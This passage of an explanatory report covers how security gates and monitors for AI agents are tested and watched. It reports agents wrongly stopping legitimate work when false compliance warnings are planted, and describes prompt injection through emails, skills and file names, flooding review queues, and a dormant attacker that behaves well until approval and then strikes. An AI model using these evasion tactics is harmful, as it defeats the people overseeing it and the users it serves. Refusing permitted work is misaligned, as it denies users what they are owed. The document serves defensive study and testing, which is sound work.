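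Setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest one reduced the overruns from 27% to 1%. But the share of items the system accepted fell from 62% to 2%, so nearly everything would have gone to a person. Even then, no theorem covers a group harder than any in the calibration data.

A gate operator should certify a limit on the share of attacks that the gate misses, as in the calibration method that Ray tested, rather than on the share of accepted actions that are attacks. If 10 of 10,000 actions are attacks, a gate that accepts everything has an error rate of 0.1% among accepted actions, so it would meet a 1% limit without stopping any attacks.

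### Execute, ask or refuse

For some actions, a security gate should ask a person rather than refuse. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small language model to choose between executing an action, asking a person and refusing. The model receives the user's task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes a note about the user's preferences.

It should ask in five situations:

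- an important detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment;
- the authority for the action is unclear or second-hand;
- the action is irreversible and has a large effect;
- the target is ambiguous;
- the agent has assumed something about the current state without checking it.

These situations all involve something missing from the request, so they can apply to an attack whose method nobody has seen. The 900-euro refund would qualify because its only authority is an email. The situations would not cover an attack that supplies every detail and looks like routine work.

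Safety Sentry assigns a probability to each route. If refusal is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q reaches a threshold, τ. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for execute, 30% for ask and 20% for refuse. Then q is 0.625, so the model asks if τ is 0.68 and executes if τ is 0.5. An operator can choose a high τ for a password store and a low one for support tickets without retraining the model. Changing τ never overrides a refusal.

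With τ at 0.68, Safety Sentry chose the correct route for 91% of 1,436 test actions. It asked about 5% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of 18 comparison models, was correct 73% of the time, with corresponding error rates of 14% and 15%. However, Safety Sentry, unlike the comparison models, had trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test. Two language models wrote the first labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

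The more relevant result comes from an email service that Chen and colleagues kept out of training. Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85% there, while Opus scored 81%. Safety Sentry needlessly questioned 16% of the actions it should have executed and wrongly executed 8% of those it should have asked about. Most of the decline came from extra questions, which are the safer error but use reviewers' time. The service was new, but the kinds of risk came from the same list, and no attacker revised an action after seeing how it was routed.

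q is still a form of confidence, so if an unseen attack looks routine to the model, q will be close to 1 and any practical threshold will let the attack through. Notes about the user can cause similar errors. On 100 cases that depended on such notes, contradictory or outdated ones raised the share of wrongly executed actions from 6% to 12%. An attacker who could add a false standing approval to those notes might not need to disguise the action.

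### Remembering what the gate denied

A blocked agent may try to reach the same result by another route. In *ClawSentry*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a gate that records the effects it has denied. It describes each action by its effect and target, so deleting a password file produces a matching record whether the agent uses a shell command, a script or a file tool.

ClawSentry compares each new action with the denied effects from the same session before it runs its usual checks. Fixed rules handle exact repeats. If the match is uncertain, the action goes to a model that can read files and the session's history but can't run commands or change anything. ClawSentry may also use another model to check whether the action follows up an earlier denial, but that model can't decide what happens next.

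In the shop, this memory could connect a blocked refund with a later attempt to send the same person store credit. It wouldn't connect the dishonest customer's first email with a second one from a new address, because ClawSentry's records last only one session. The shop could extend the memory by also recording the receiving account, which may be harder for an attacker to replace than an email address.

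Wang and colleagues measured the value of two components on 60 cases with malicious skills. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did the tasks, running GPT-5.4.

| Version of the gate | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| Without the memory of denials | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| Without the review of new skills | 23.7% | 30.5% |

With technical failures excluded, the first two rates are 7 successful attacks in 55 cases and 11 in 57. Chance could easily produce a difference of four attacks, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the memory helps. Tasks like these often fail even without an attack. In a related test without ClawSentry, the agent completed 50% of tasks with clean skills and 32% with malicious ones.

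ClawSentry's results also support quarantine over a warning in a skill's documentation. When it refused to admit suspicious skills, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 24.6% when it admitted them with such a warning. The agent read that warning alongside the attacker's instructions. When the agent received a separate warning while it was working, 10.5% of attacks succeeded, but the test was too small to distinguish this from 8.5%.

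To limit reviewing work, ClawSentry uses rules first, then a quick check by a model, and finally a longer investigation. Over 300 runs, the rules processed 8,310 events. The quick check examined 1,036 of them and the investigation 114, for a total of 1,150 model reviews, equivalent to 13.8% of the number of events. No people took part, and the test treated every deferred action as blocked. If people did reviews at the same rate, 10,000 actions would take them 115 hours at five minutes per review.

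None of the attacks in these tests adapted to ClawSentry. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who knew ClawSentry's rules could look for wording that passes them or plant evidence to mislead its reviewing models.

### What reviewers can catch

Suppose a larger retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and the gate sends 3% of them to people who spend five minutes on each. Those 300 reviews take 25 hours a day, slightly more than three full-time jobs.

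Suppose also that 10 of the actions are unseen attacks. The triggers send six of them (60%) to reviewers, who catch 70% of those, or 4.2 on average. The other 5.8 succeed, four because no trigger held them and 1.8 because a reviewer approved them.

| Change to the example | Attacks that succeed, of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Reviewers catch every attack they receive | 4.0 |
| Triggers send 90% of the attacks to review | 3.7 |
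| Tired reviewers catch only 30% | 8.2 |

All of these rates are assumptions, but the example shows that better triggers would help, because even perfect reviewers can't stop the four attacks they never receive. The triggers are already far better than chance, since a random 3% sample would include only 0.3 of the 10 attacks on average.

With six attacks among 300 reviews, a reviewer sees 49 harmless actions for every attack. Huang and Zhou warn of approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" by reflex after too many requests, though they don't measure it. Chen and colleagues trace the concern to research on automation from 1997 onwards. An operator can measure this fatigue by inserting harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should reject, and without that measurement the retailer has no reason to believe the 70% figure.

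A misleading summary can also lead a reviewer to approve a harmful action. If the agent has read a hostile email, its summary may repeat the attacker's false claim that a manager approved the refund. Another model's summary can have the same fault, just as the judge model accepted false assurances of safety. The shop should therefore show the bookkeeper the amount, the receiving account and the account that paid, taken directly from the payment system. The bookkeeper can read the agent's explanation afterwards.

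An attacker can also flood the queue with harmless requests that look suspicious. Suppose 300 such requests are added to the day in the example, and reviewers can still read only 300 of the 600. If they choose at random, on average they see three of the six attacks and stop 2.1. If the system releases every unread request, 7.9 attacks succeed. If it refuses them, 4.9 succeed, but it also refuses about 147 honest actions. Limiting how many requests each customer can have in the queue would make flooding harder, and reviewing the largest payments first would reduce the loss.

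### False warnings that stop useful work

Sometimes the attacker wants the agent to stop. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false compliance warnings in documents and other material that agents read during legitimate tasks. The real records showed no restriction, so the agents should have continued, checking first if necessary.

The study used 51 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they included the warning. It counted an attack as successful if the agent completed only the version without the warning. A second test added instructions to put caution first and stop at any sign of risk.

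| Model | Work stopped, original instructions | Work stopped, caution-first instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks under both sets of instructions, so a developer who tested only clean tasks would have seen no drop in task completion from the extra caution. GPT-5.4 completed fewer clean tasks when told to be cautious, which makes its result harder to interpret.

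Some agents responded more to alarming words than to the facts. On seven tasks with a real legal hold, DeepSeek always stopped when a document announced the hold as a warning, but never when the document only stated the facts. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. The pattern was inconsistent in a second setting, where agents wrote and published documents.

Xiao tested a defence called Verify-Before-Abstain. Each record had a label showing how much to trust its source. If a warning came from an untrusted source, the agent had to look for support for it in official records or in the content itself before stopping. The table shows how many of 15 document tasks the agents completed despite a false warning.

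| Model | Original instructions | Caution first | Verify-Before-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

Most of the defence's improvement over caution-first instructions came from undoing the harm those instructions had caused. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 38% of the work with the defence, compared with 50% under its original instructions, and Gemini completed 75%, compared with 81%.

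Forging the warning's trust label had little effect in the document tasks because the agents could still check the warning against the official record. When Xiao also changed the official record, the agents stopped in 93% to 100% of cases, which was correct because the record now showed a real restriction. The defence therefore relies on records that the attacker can't edit. The experiment supplied the trust labels, so it didn't test how a real system would establish where a document came from.

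Checking before stopping didn't reliably protect confidential data. In seven publishing tasks with confidential content, leaks fell from four to one with Gemini and from three to two with DeepSeek, but rose from two to three with GPT-5.4. Seven tasks are too few to show whether the defence helped or hurt.

If a customer's email claims that an order is under investigation, the shop's agent should look up the order instead of stopping or ignoring the claim. If the records can't settle the matter, the bookkeeper has to decide, so an attacker can still take up five minutes of the bookkeeper's time by inventing a warning that the agent can't check.

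## How should a gate be tested, watched and described after release?

No single test can establish how well the furniture shop's gate works, because different questions about it need different test cases, written by different people. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate language systems, likewise recommends choosing test cases to suit the evaluation's purpose.

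| Test | Question it answers | Who writes the attacks | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus | Did a change break something that used to work? | The developer, from known attacks | After every change |
| Held-out families | Does detection carry over to a family the gate has no rules or examples for? | The developer | Before each major version |
| Sealed corpus | What did the developer fail to think of? | Outsiders who haven't seen the gate | Once per batch of cases |
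| Adaptive attack | How much effort does it take to get through? | Attackers who respond to the verdicts | Before release and after major changes |

If the detector learns from examples, the developer can leave one attack family at a time out of training, as Nayan and colleagues did with AdvGuard. If it uses fixed rules, the developer can switch off the rules written for one family and count how many of its attacks the remaining rules catch. Either way, the developer repeats the test for every family and reports the worst result as well as the average.

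Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, applied this idea to 18 collections of attacks and harmless text in *When Benchmarks Lie*. When the training and test texts came from the same collections, the detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time, this fell to 91.2%, so wrong rankings became about 22 times as common. One reason was that a detector could score well by recognising which collection a text came from. A classifier could name the collection with 96.6% accuracy, and several collections contained only attacks or only harmless text. Holding out a collection doesn't necessarily hold out an attack family, because other collections may contain the same kind of attack.

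The people who write the sealed corpus should see the policy but not the gate's rules or earlier cases. Under those conditions, Zabolotnii's gate missed 44% of the faults. Independent tests are still uncommon. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 agents in which 83% of the claimed defences had no independent verification.

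### Keeping variants of a case together

Reworded copies of a case can spoil a test if they appear in both the training and test data. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark of 40,479 distinct prompts for testing prompt-injection detectors. For the two rarest attack types, a language model wrote three rewordings of each real example.

About 77% of the prompts in Shire and Kim's main collection are training data. If they had assigned each prompt at random, a test prompt with three other versions of the same source case would have had a 98.8% chance (1 − 0.226³) of having at least one of them in the training data. A detector could then pass the test by memorising that version, without being able to recognise a new attack. Shire and Kim therefore put every reworded or disguised version of a source case in the same split. They also published checksums, short codes computed from the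 files, so that anyone can tell if a case has changed since the benchmark was frozen.

The same precaution applies to a gate with handwritten rules. If the developer writes a rule after reading one version of an attack, all other versions of that attack belong in the regression corpus.

Keeping related examples on the same side of the split doesn't remove every similarity between training and test data. The same language model wrote the rewordings on both sides, and the best detector had an F1 of 0.997 on model-written test cases but 0.983 on the rest. Both sides can also contain the same attack families. That detector caught 98.7% of 405 disguised attacks, but the training data contained the same three kinds of disguise, so Shire and Kim present this as a test of familiar disguises only.

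### Declaring the attack budget

The result of an adaptive attack means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) give success rates for different numbers of attempts against two of Anthropic's models. VentureBeat does the same for a third, Claude Opus 4.6, in two settings. The tests differed, so the rows below are not a ranking of the models.

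| Target | Success with one attempt | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The developer can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred attempts is only 63%, probably because some targets resist nearly every attempt while others fail early. The rate also depends on the setting. Against Opus 4.6, the same kind of attack had a success rate of zero in a coding setting and 78.6% in a graphical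 interface. Added safeguards reduced the latter to 57.1%.

A declared budget should include the setting, the number of attempts per target, the people or models that attacked, what they could observe, and whether success means passing the gate or obtaining the refund.

Reporting results by attack method also helps. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models in which the success of each attack strategy varied widely from model to model. Cisco recommends publishing a success rate for every strategy and holding back a model for review if its results on the most successful kinds of attack worsen by more than three percentage points. A gate with fixed rules can have a stricter condition, where a single newly missed case stops a release, because its verdicts on a frozen corpus don't vary by chance.

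### What to do with a newly found miss

Suppose the outside authors put an instruction in the name of an attached photo and discover that the shop's gate never inspects those names. The developer should first search the logs for the same method, in case someone has already used it. The developer should then add a rule that inspects all file names, not just one that blocks this wording.

The case then joins the frozen corpus, along with a harmless photo that has an odd file name, so that later tests can reveal both a broken rule and a new false alarm. The case no longer counts as unseen evidence, because the developer wrote the rule to catch it. Catching it again shows only that the rule runs. Somebody who hasn't read the rule has to write new cases to test whether the repair works more widely.

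Shire and Kim's attempt to reduce false alarms shows the danger of testing a fix only on examples similar to its training data. Their best detector wrongly flagged 48% of the harmless security questions they had written themselves and 31% of those from public collections. After they retrained it with 419 additional handwritten harmless examples, the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% on their own questions but stayed at 31% on the public ones. None of the test questions had been in the training data, but their own questions resembled the added examples, so testing on those questions alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

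Adding every successful attack to the corpus can also give a false sense of coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a comparison of two automated attack tools on the same small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both. Attackers hijacked up to 19 of 40 tasks on the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 on the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested.

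The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few techniques. Both tools rewarded variety, but they measured it by wording, so a change of capital letters could count as variety. The comparison used only 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, so it is a stress test and not an estimate of ordinary risk. It still supports sorting new misses by technique and counting the techniques, because the shop's corpus could hold a thousand versions of the file-name attack and still cover only one technique.

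### Keeping some cases fresh

Sealed cases can lose their value even if nobody reads them or writes rules for them. Suppose a developer runs 20 versions of a gate, each with a true miss rate of 10%, on the same 100 sealed attacks. If their errors are independent, there is about a 69% chance that at least one version will miss five or fewer. If the developer then chose that version and published its score, the published miss rate would be 5% or less, at most half the true rate.

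The shop could ask outsiders for 400 attacks, which the outsiders would keep and divide by source case into four batches. Before each major release, the developer would freeze the gate's version, and the outsiders would open one batch and run it once. The developer could then read that batch, correct the gate where it missed attacks, and move the cases to the frozen corpus. The remaining batches would stay sealed for later releases.

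Each new batch also needs new attack techniques. If one language model writes all 400 cases, the last batch will probably contain the same techniques as the first. Different authors help, as do recent incidents and attacks found in the shop's own traffic. Testing on one batch of 100 cases gives a much wider confidence interval than testing on all 400, but opening all four batches at once would leave the shop with no fresh cases for the next release.

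### An attacker who waits for approval

Even perfect testing can't detect an attack that hasn't started. Suppose the shop's returns skill fetches some of its instructions from a web page the skill's author controls. The author can keep the page harmless until the shop approves the skill, then change it.

Singh calculates how much harm this strategy can do. An attacker who behaves exactly like an unattacked system until approval can afterwards cause an expected excess of at least

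H(v − p)(1 − g)

harmful events, where:

- H is the number of tasks that run without inspection after approval;
- v is the chance of a harmful event in each task while the attacker is active;
- p is the chance of such an event without the attack;
- g is the largest chance the tester accepts of failing to approve an unattacked system.

An inactive attacker passes as often as an unattacked system, which is at least 1 − g of the time. Each of the H tasks then adds v − p harmful events on average. With H = 40, v = 0.9, p = 0.225 and g = 0.05, the result is

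40 × (0.9 − 0.225) × 0.95 = 25.65,

or about 25.7 extra events. The number of test cases does not appear in the formula, so a longer test leaves the result unchanged unless it also makes approval of unattacked systems rarer. A tester could reduce the harm to zero by never approving anything, but the shop would then have no agent.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can tell when approval happens and keeps access afterwards, and that nobody inspects the later tasks or withdraws the approval. Singh tested the strategy on a simulated banking agent that had passed its assessment. The agent made a forbidden transfer or password change in 96 of 192 tasks when the attack was active, and in none of the 191 tasks that finished when it was inactive.

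Keeping the approval date secret may not be enough. In another test, a language-model attacker had to guess when the assessment had ended. It caused 2.07 violations per run with unreliable hints and 1.41 with meaningless ones. However, some outcomes were missing, and counting all of them against the finding would leave no clear difference.

### Monitoring with the power to stop the agent

Revocable approval breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Singh tested a monitor that checked the result of every task and could permanently stop the agent. It did so when the record of results was, on average, at least 20 times as probable under a range of violation rates above 5% as under a rate of 5%. A violation on the first task would bring this ratio to 10.5, and a second on the next task would bring it to about 138 and stop the agent.

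If an unattacked agent's violation rate never exceeds 5%, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of falsely stopping it over the whole run, even though it checks after every task. Singh also tested a simpler monitor that compared a 5% violation rate with a single higher rate, 50%. Each run offered 24 tasks, and the attacker knew the monitor's rule and its current reading.

| Average per run | No monitor | Monitor with a range of rates | Monitor with one higher rate |
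|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12.00 | 3.81 | 4.71 |
| Tasks carried out | 24.00 | 12.21 | 16.69 |
| Violations per 100 tasks carried out | 50 | 31 | 28 |

The monitor with a range of rates reduced violations by 68%, but the agent carried out only about half of its tasks (12.21). At the original rate of one violation in two tasks, that many tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping the agent accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The other 2.3 didn't occur because the attacker held back to avoid an alarm. A shop would have to compare the avoided losses with the cost of doing the remaining work by hand.

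That monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 unattacked ones. But the unattacked runs contained no violations, so they hardly tested how the monitor would respond to an agent's ordinary mistakes. Better attackers could do more damage, and Singh calculates that an ideal one could expect 5.62 violations against this monitor under the planned conditions. Singh has not released the code or the records, so outsiders can't yet check the experiment.

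The monitor also relied on a separate program that examined the final state of every simulated account and reported each violation immediately and correctly. The shop has no such program, so if nobody there recognises a fraudulent refund, a monitor will count the refund as a success.

### What to watch when the attack is invisible

The shop can look for the consequences of an attack without knowing how it got through. Four kinds of evidence are useful.

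**Effects.** The bookkeeper can compare refunds with the furniture that was returned, and look for new receiving accounts or a rise in customer complaints. This evidence may arrive too late. In the assessment of 100 agents, 38% could complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could plausibly respond, so the shop still needs its payment limits.

**Denied attempts.** A series of blocked refunds to the same account may mean an attacker is looking for a way past the gate. If the blocks suddenly stop, the attacker may have given up or may have succeeded, so the bookkeeper should check what the gate allowed next. Seeing this pattern requires a record of every denial. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) announces a test that penalises products for blocking attacks without logging them.

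**Planted decoys.** The shop can store a fake password or customer record that no honest task needs, so any use of it deserves investigation, however the attacker disguised the attack. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which studies the theft of passwords and keys through agents, traces this method to earlier work on "honeytokens", planted secrets whose use reveals an intrusion. A decoy catches only attackers who touch it, so it would miss a fraudulent refund on a real order.

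**Random audits of allowed actions.** A person checks a random sample of the refunds the gate allowed against order records, bank records and, if necessary, the customer's account by phone. The sample is random because choosing refunds that look suspicious would miss the same kinds of attack that the gate misses.

Suppose the gate allows 1,000 refunds in a month, ten of them fraudulent. Auditing 50 at random gives about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. Three months of such audits raise that to 79%. Reaching 95% in a single month would take about 260 audits. The shop could audit the largest refunds more heavily, as long as every refund still has some chance of being selected.

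Random audits also provide a random sample of real traffic, which the frozen corpus lacked. If 300 audits found no fraud, the rule of three would put the fraud rate among that period's allowed refunds below about 1%, assuming the auditors recognise every fraud they see. That bound wouldn't apply to the next month, because a dormant attacker might become active.

### A statement of residual risk

Buyers and operators need to know which version of a gate was tested and what remains unprotected. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a published assessment in which the security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about version 26.2 of FIOR's product, which checks agents' permissions before they act. According to FIOR, the report found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, concerning accessibility. Naming the assessor and version is useful,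 but a buyer can't work out an attack success rate or a maximum loss from a count of claims.

The furniture shop could publish something like the following. The test results are invented, and the limits are those of the earlier examples.

> This statement covers version 3.2 of the gate, together with the refund agent and payment limits in use on the test date. The shop's developer ran 600 known attacks from six families, and the gate stopped them all. When the rules for one family at a time were switched off, the remaining rules stopped 35% to 90% of that family's attacks. An outside firm that had not seen the gate wrote 100 more attacks and 100 honest requests. The gate allowed 18 of the attacks and held 4 of the honest requests. The firm then attacked a copy of the whole system in 40 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each. Its testers, who knew the rules and saw every verdict but no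 scores, obtained a forbidden refund in 14 scenarios. Nobody has tested instructions in images or voice messages, attacks spread across several customer accounts, or skills that change after installation. Operators should assume that the gate misses all of these. One wrongly allowed refund can cost up to 50 euros, and repeated misses can cost up to 250 euros a day and 1,000 euros in any 30 days. These limits do not cover refunds that the bookkeeper approves. An attack can also expose up to 20 customer records a day, which the shop cannot undo. The shop will repeat the tests after any change to the language model, tools, rules or payment limits, after a confirmed miss or any use of a decoy, and at least every six months.

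The same shop could truthfully advertise "100% detection" because its gate stopped all 600 known attacks. A buyer would not learn that outsiders got 18 of 100 new attacks past the gate, or that a persistent attacker succeeded in 14 of 40 scenarios. The slogan also omits the payment limits, which protect the shop when detection fails.

Headlines about real systems can have the same fault. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.3%. The article also reports a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts in a more general test.

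A developer who openly reports an 18% miss rate can look worse than a competitor who reports catching 100% of attacks, even though the two numbers come from different tests. A buyer who wants to compare the gates should have the same outsiders attack both with the same budget.
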